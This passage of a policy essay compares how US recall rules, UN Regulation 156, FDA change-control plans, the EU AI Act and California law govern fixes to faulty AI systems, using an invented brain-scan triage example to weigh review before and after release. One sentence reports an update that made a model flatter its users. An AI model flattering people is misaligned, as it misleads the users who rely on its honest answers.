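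Published policies are fairly clear about who can approve a release, but much less clear about who must withdraw a model and when. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a government order, not a threshold in its own policy.

### How the law treats a correction

An American carmaker does not need approval from the regulator, NHTSA, before it changes a car's software. Under federal recall rules, it must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that the defect exists. It normally has 60 days from the report to notify owners. These duties apply even if every car has already received a correction over the network. Waymo, for example, decided on its school-bus recall 15 days after the last car received the hotfix.

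A recall filed after the fix still puts the cause and the number of cars on public record and gives the regulator something to check. The main weakness is that the five-day reporting deadline runs from when the company itself decides there is a defect, so a slow internal process delays the report. NHTSA can argue, though, that the company should have recognised the defect sooner.

Under UN Regulation 156, the authorities first certify a carmaker's process for updating vehicle software, for up to three years at a time. The EU has required this for all new vehicles since July 2024, but the United States does not apply the regulation. The carmaker has to identify which vehicles an update suits, record what it changes, protect it from tampering, and make sure a failed update leaves the vehicle safe. It can release most updates under this certificate. If an update affects a system that the authorities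 approved, such as the brakes or automated steering, the update may need a new or extended approval first.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets medical device makers get some changes approved in advance. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. A maker submits a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the data and tests for each one, and the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan exactly.

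Under the EU AI Act, if a high-risk system breaks the act's rules, its provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also report serious incidents. A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system complies, which many providers carry out themselves. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider set out at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

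One provision of the act could slow a correction. Before informing the authorities, a provider must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly advises companies to copy the evidence before they contain an incident. A developer that automatically saves each version, its settings and its logs can preserve the evidence while containing the incident. Otherwise, it may have to either delay containment to copy the evidence or lose some of it.

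These high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most systems and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The duty to report serious incidents with the largest general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. A voluntary EU code of practice adds deadlines for these reports, and California has had its own reporting law since January 2026.

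| Rule | Approval before a fix | Deadline for reporting | Clock starts when the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recalls | No | 5 working days | Determines that a safety defect exists |
| FDA, corrections that reduce a health risk | Only if the change needs a new application | 10 working days | Begins the correction |
| FDA, deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Does not apply | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Learns of the event, or of the need for action |
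| UN Regulation 156 | Only if the update affects an existing approval | None for ordinary corrections | Does not apply |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | New assessment after a substantial modification | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread harm or critical infrastructure | Learns of the incident |
| EU code of practice, largest general models | No | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious security breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | Learns that its model was involved |
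| California, largest AI models | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Discovers the incident, or the imminent risk |

None of these deadlines applies to the fix, so a company could meet them all and still take months to correct the fault.

### A scan reader that misses bleeding

Suppose hospitals use a model to check head scans and move those that show bleeding in the brain to the front of the radiologists' queue. It checks 10,000 scans a day, of which 1,000 show bleeding, and it catches 95% of these. Then some hospitals install a new type of scanner. These scanners produce 400 scans a day, of which 40 show bleeding, and the model catches only 70% of these, so ten more patients a day wait too long for a radiologist.

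Switching the model off for these scans would make things worse, because the model still catches 28 of the 40. A better stopgap is to tell hospitals to treat every scan from the new scanner as urgent. The maker can send this instruction at once and report it to the FDA within ten working days. If staff follow it for 90% of the scans, the number of extra delayed patients falls from ten a day to one.

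Now suppose the maker's approved plan allows retraining on scans from new scanners. The retrained model has to catch at least 93% of bleeds in a separate test and raise no more false alarms than before. Collecting scans, retraining, testing and installing take 20 days. If the model passes, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. If it catches only 92%, the maker can't use urgency as a reason to lower the threshold.

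In the other version of the case, the model must be retrained and also changed to compare each scan with the patient's earlier ones. The plan doesn't mention this second change, so the maker probably needs a new clearance. Under FDA guidance, a change intended to make a device significantly safer is a likely reason for one. A change that only returns a device to its cleared specification usually needs no new application, but here the cleared version has the same fault. If the application takes 30 days to prepare and the FDA meets its usual goal of 90 days, the whole correction takes 140 days. It could take longer, since the 90 days exclude time spent waiting for the maker's answers, or less time if the FDA treats the case as urgent.

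| | Fix inside the plan | Fix outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Time to correction | 20 days | 140 days |
| Extra delayed patients, no stopgap | 200 | 1,400 |
| Extra delayed patients, with the stopgap | 20 | 140 |

### Review before or after

When each change must be reviewed before release, the person who decides did not build the fix and does not lose money while the service is down. A company has a strong incentive during an incident to believe that its correction works, and OpenAI released the update that made its model flatter users despite some testers' doubts. Patients can't inspect a model or choose another one on the way to hospital. If a bad update could kill people before anyone notices, an independent check before release protects them much better than a rollback and an apology afterwards.

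One argument for reviewing fixes after release, as for rolling them out immediately, is that the known fault does harm while people wait. Regulators also tend to be too cautious, because they will be blamed for approving a bad fix, but few people will blame them for taking three months over a good one. If every improvement requires an application, companies may leave small faults alone. And no agency could examine each of the 50 or more rollouts that Cloudflare started for one service in a week.

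On the invented numbers below, FDA review of a fix to the scan reader is worth the wait only if the hospitals have a good stopgap. Suppose that 10% of such fixes are bad, that review would catch half of these, and that the application and review add 120 days. A bad fix that lowered detection from 95% to 85% on all scans would delay 100 more patients a day, or 3,000 if it took 30 days to discover. Review would catch a bad fix in 5% of all cases, so it would prevent an average of 150 delays per fix (5% of 3,000). Waiting for the fix would cause 1,200 delays without the stopgap and 120 with it.

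Review after deployment also works only if it happens soon enough. The last Waymo car had received the school-bus update 354 days before NHTSA opened its query into whether that remedy was adequate. A regulator that gives up the power to block a change in advance needs prompt field data and the power to order the change withdrawn.

Approving a process in advance avoids part of this conflict. The regulator and the company agree on the tests before an emergency, when neither is in a hurry, and the company can then deploy a fix as soon as it passes. But the plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, and a plan that is too broad would amount to no review. Such plans could be more useful if they included restrictions and rollbacks as well as retraining, since restricting a system or rolling it back can limit the harm from an unforeseen fault while the permanent fix is reviewed.
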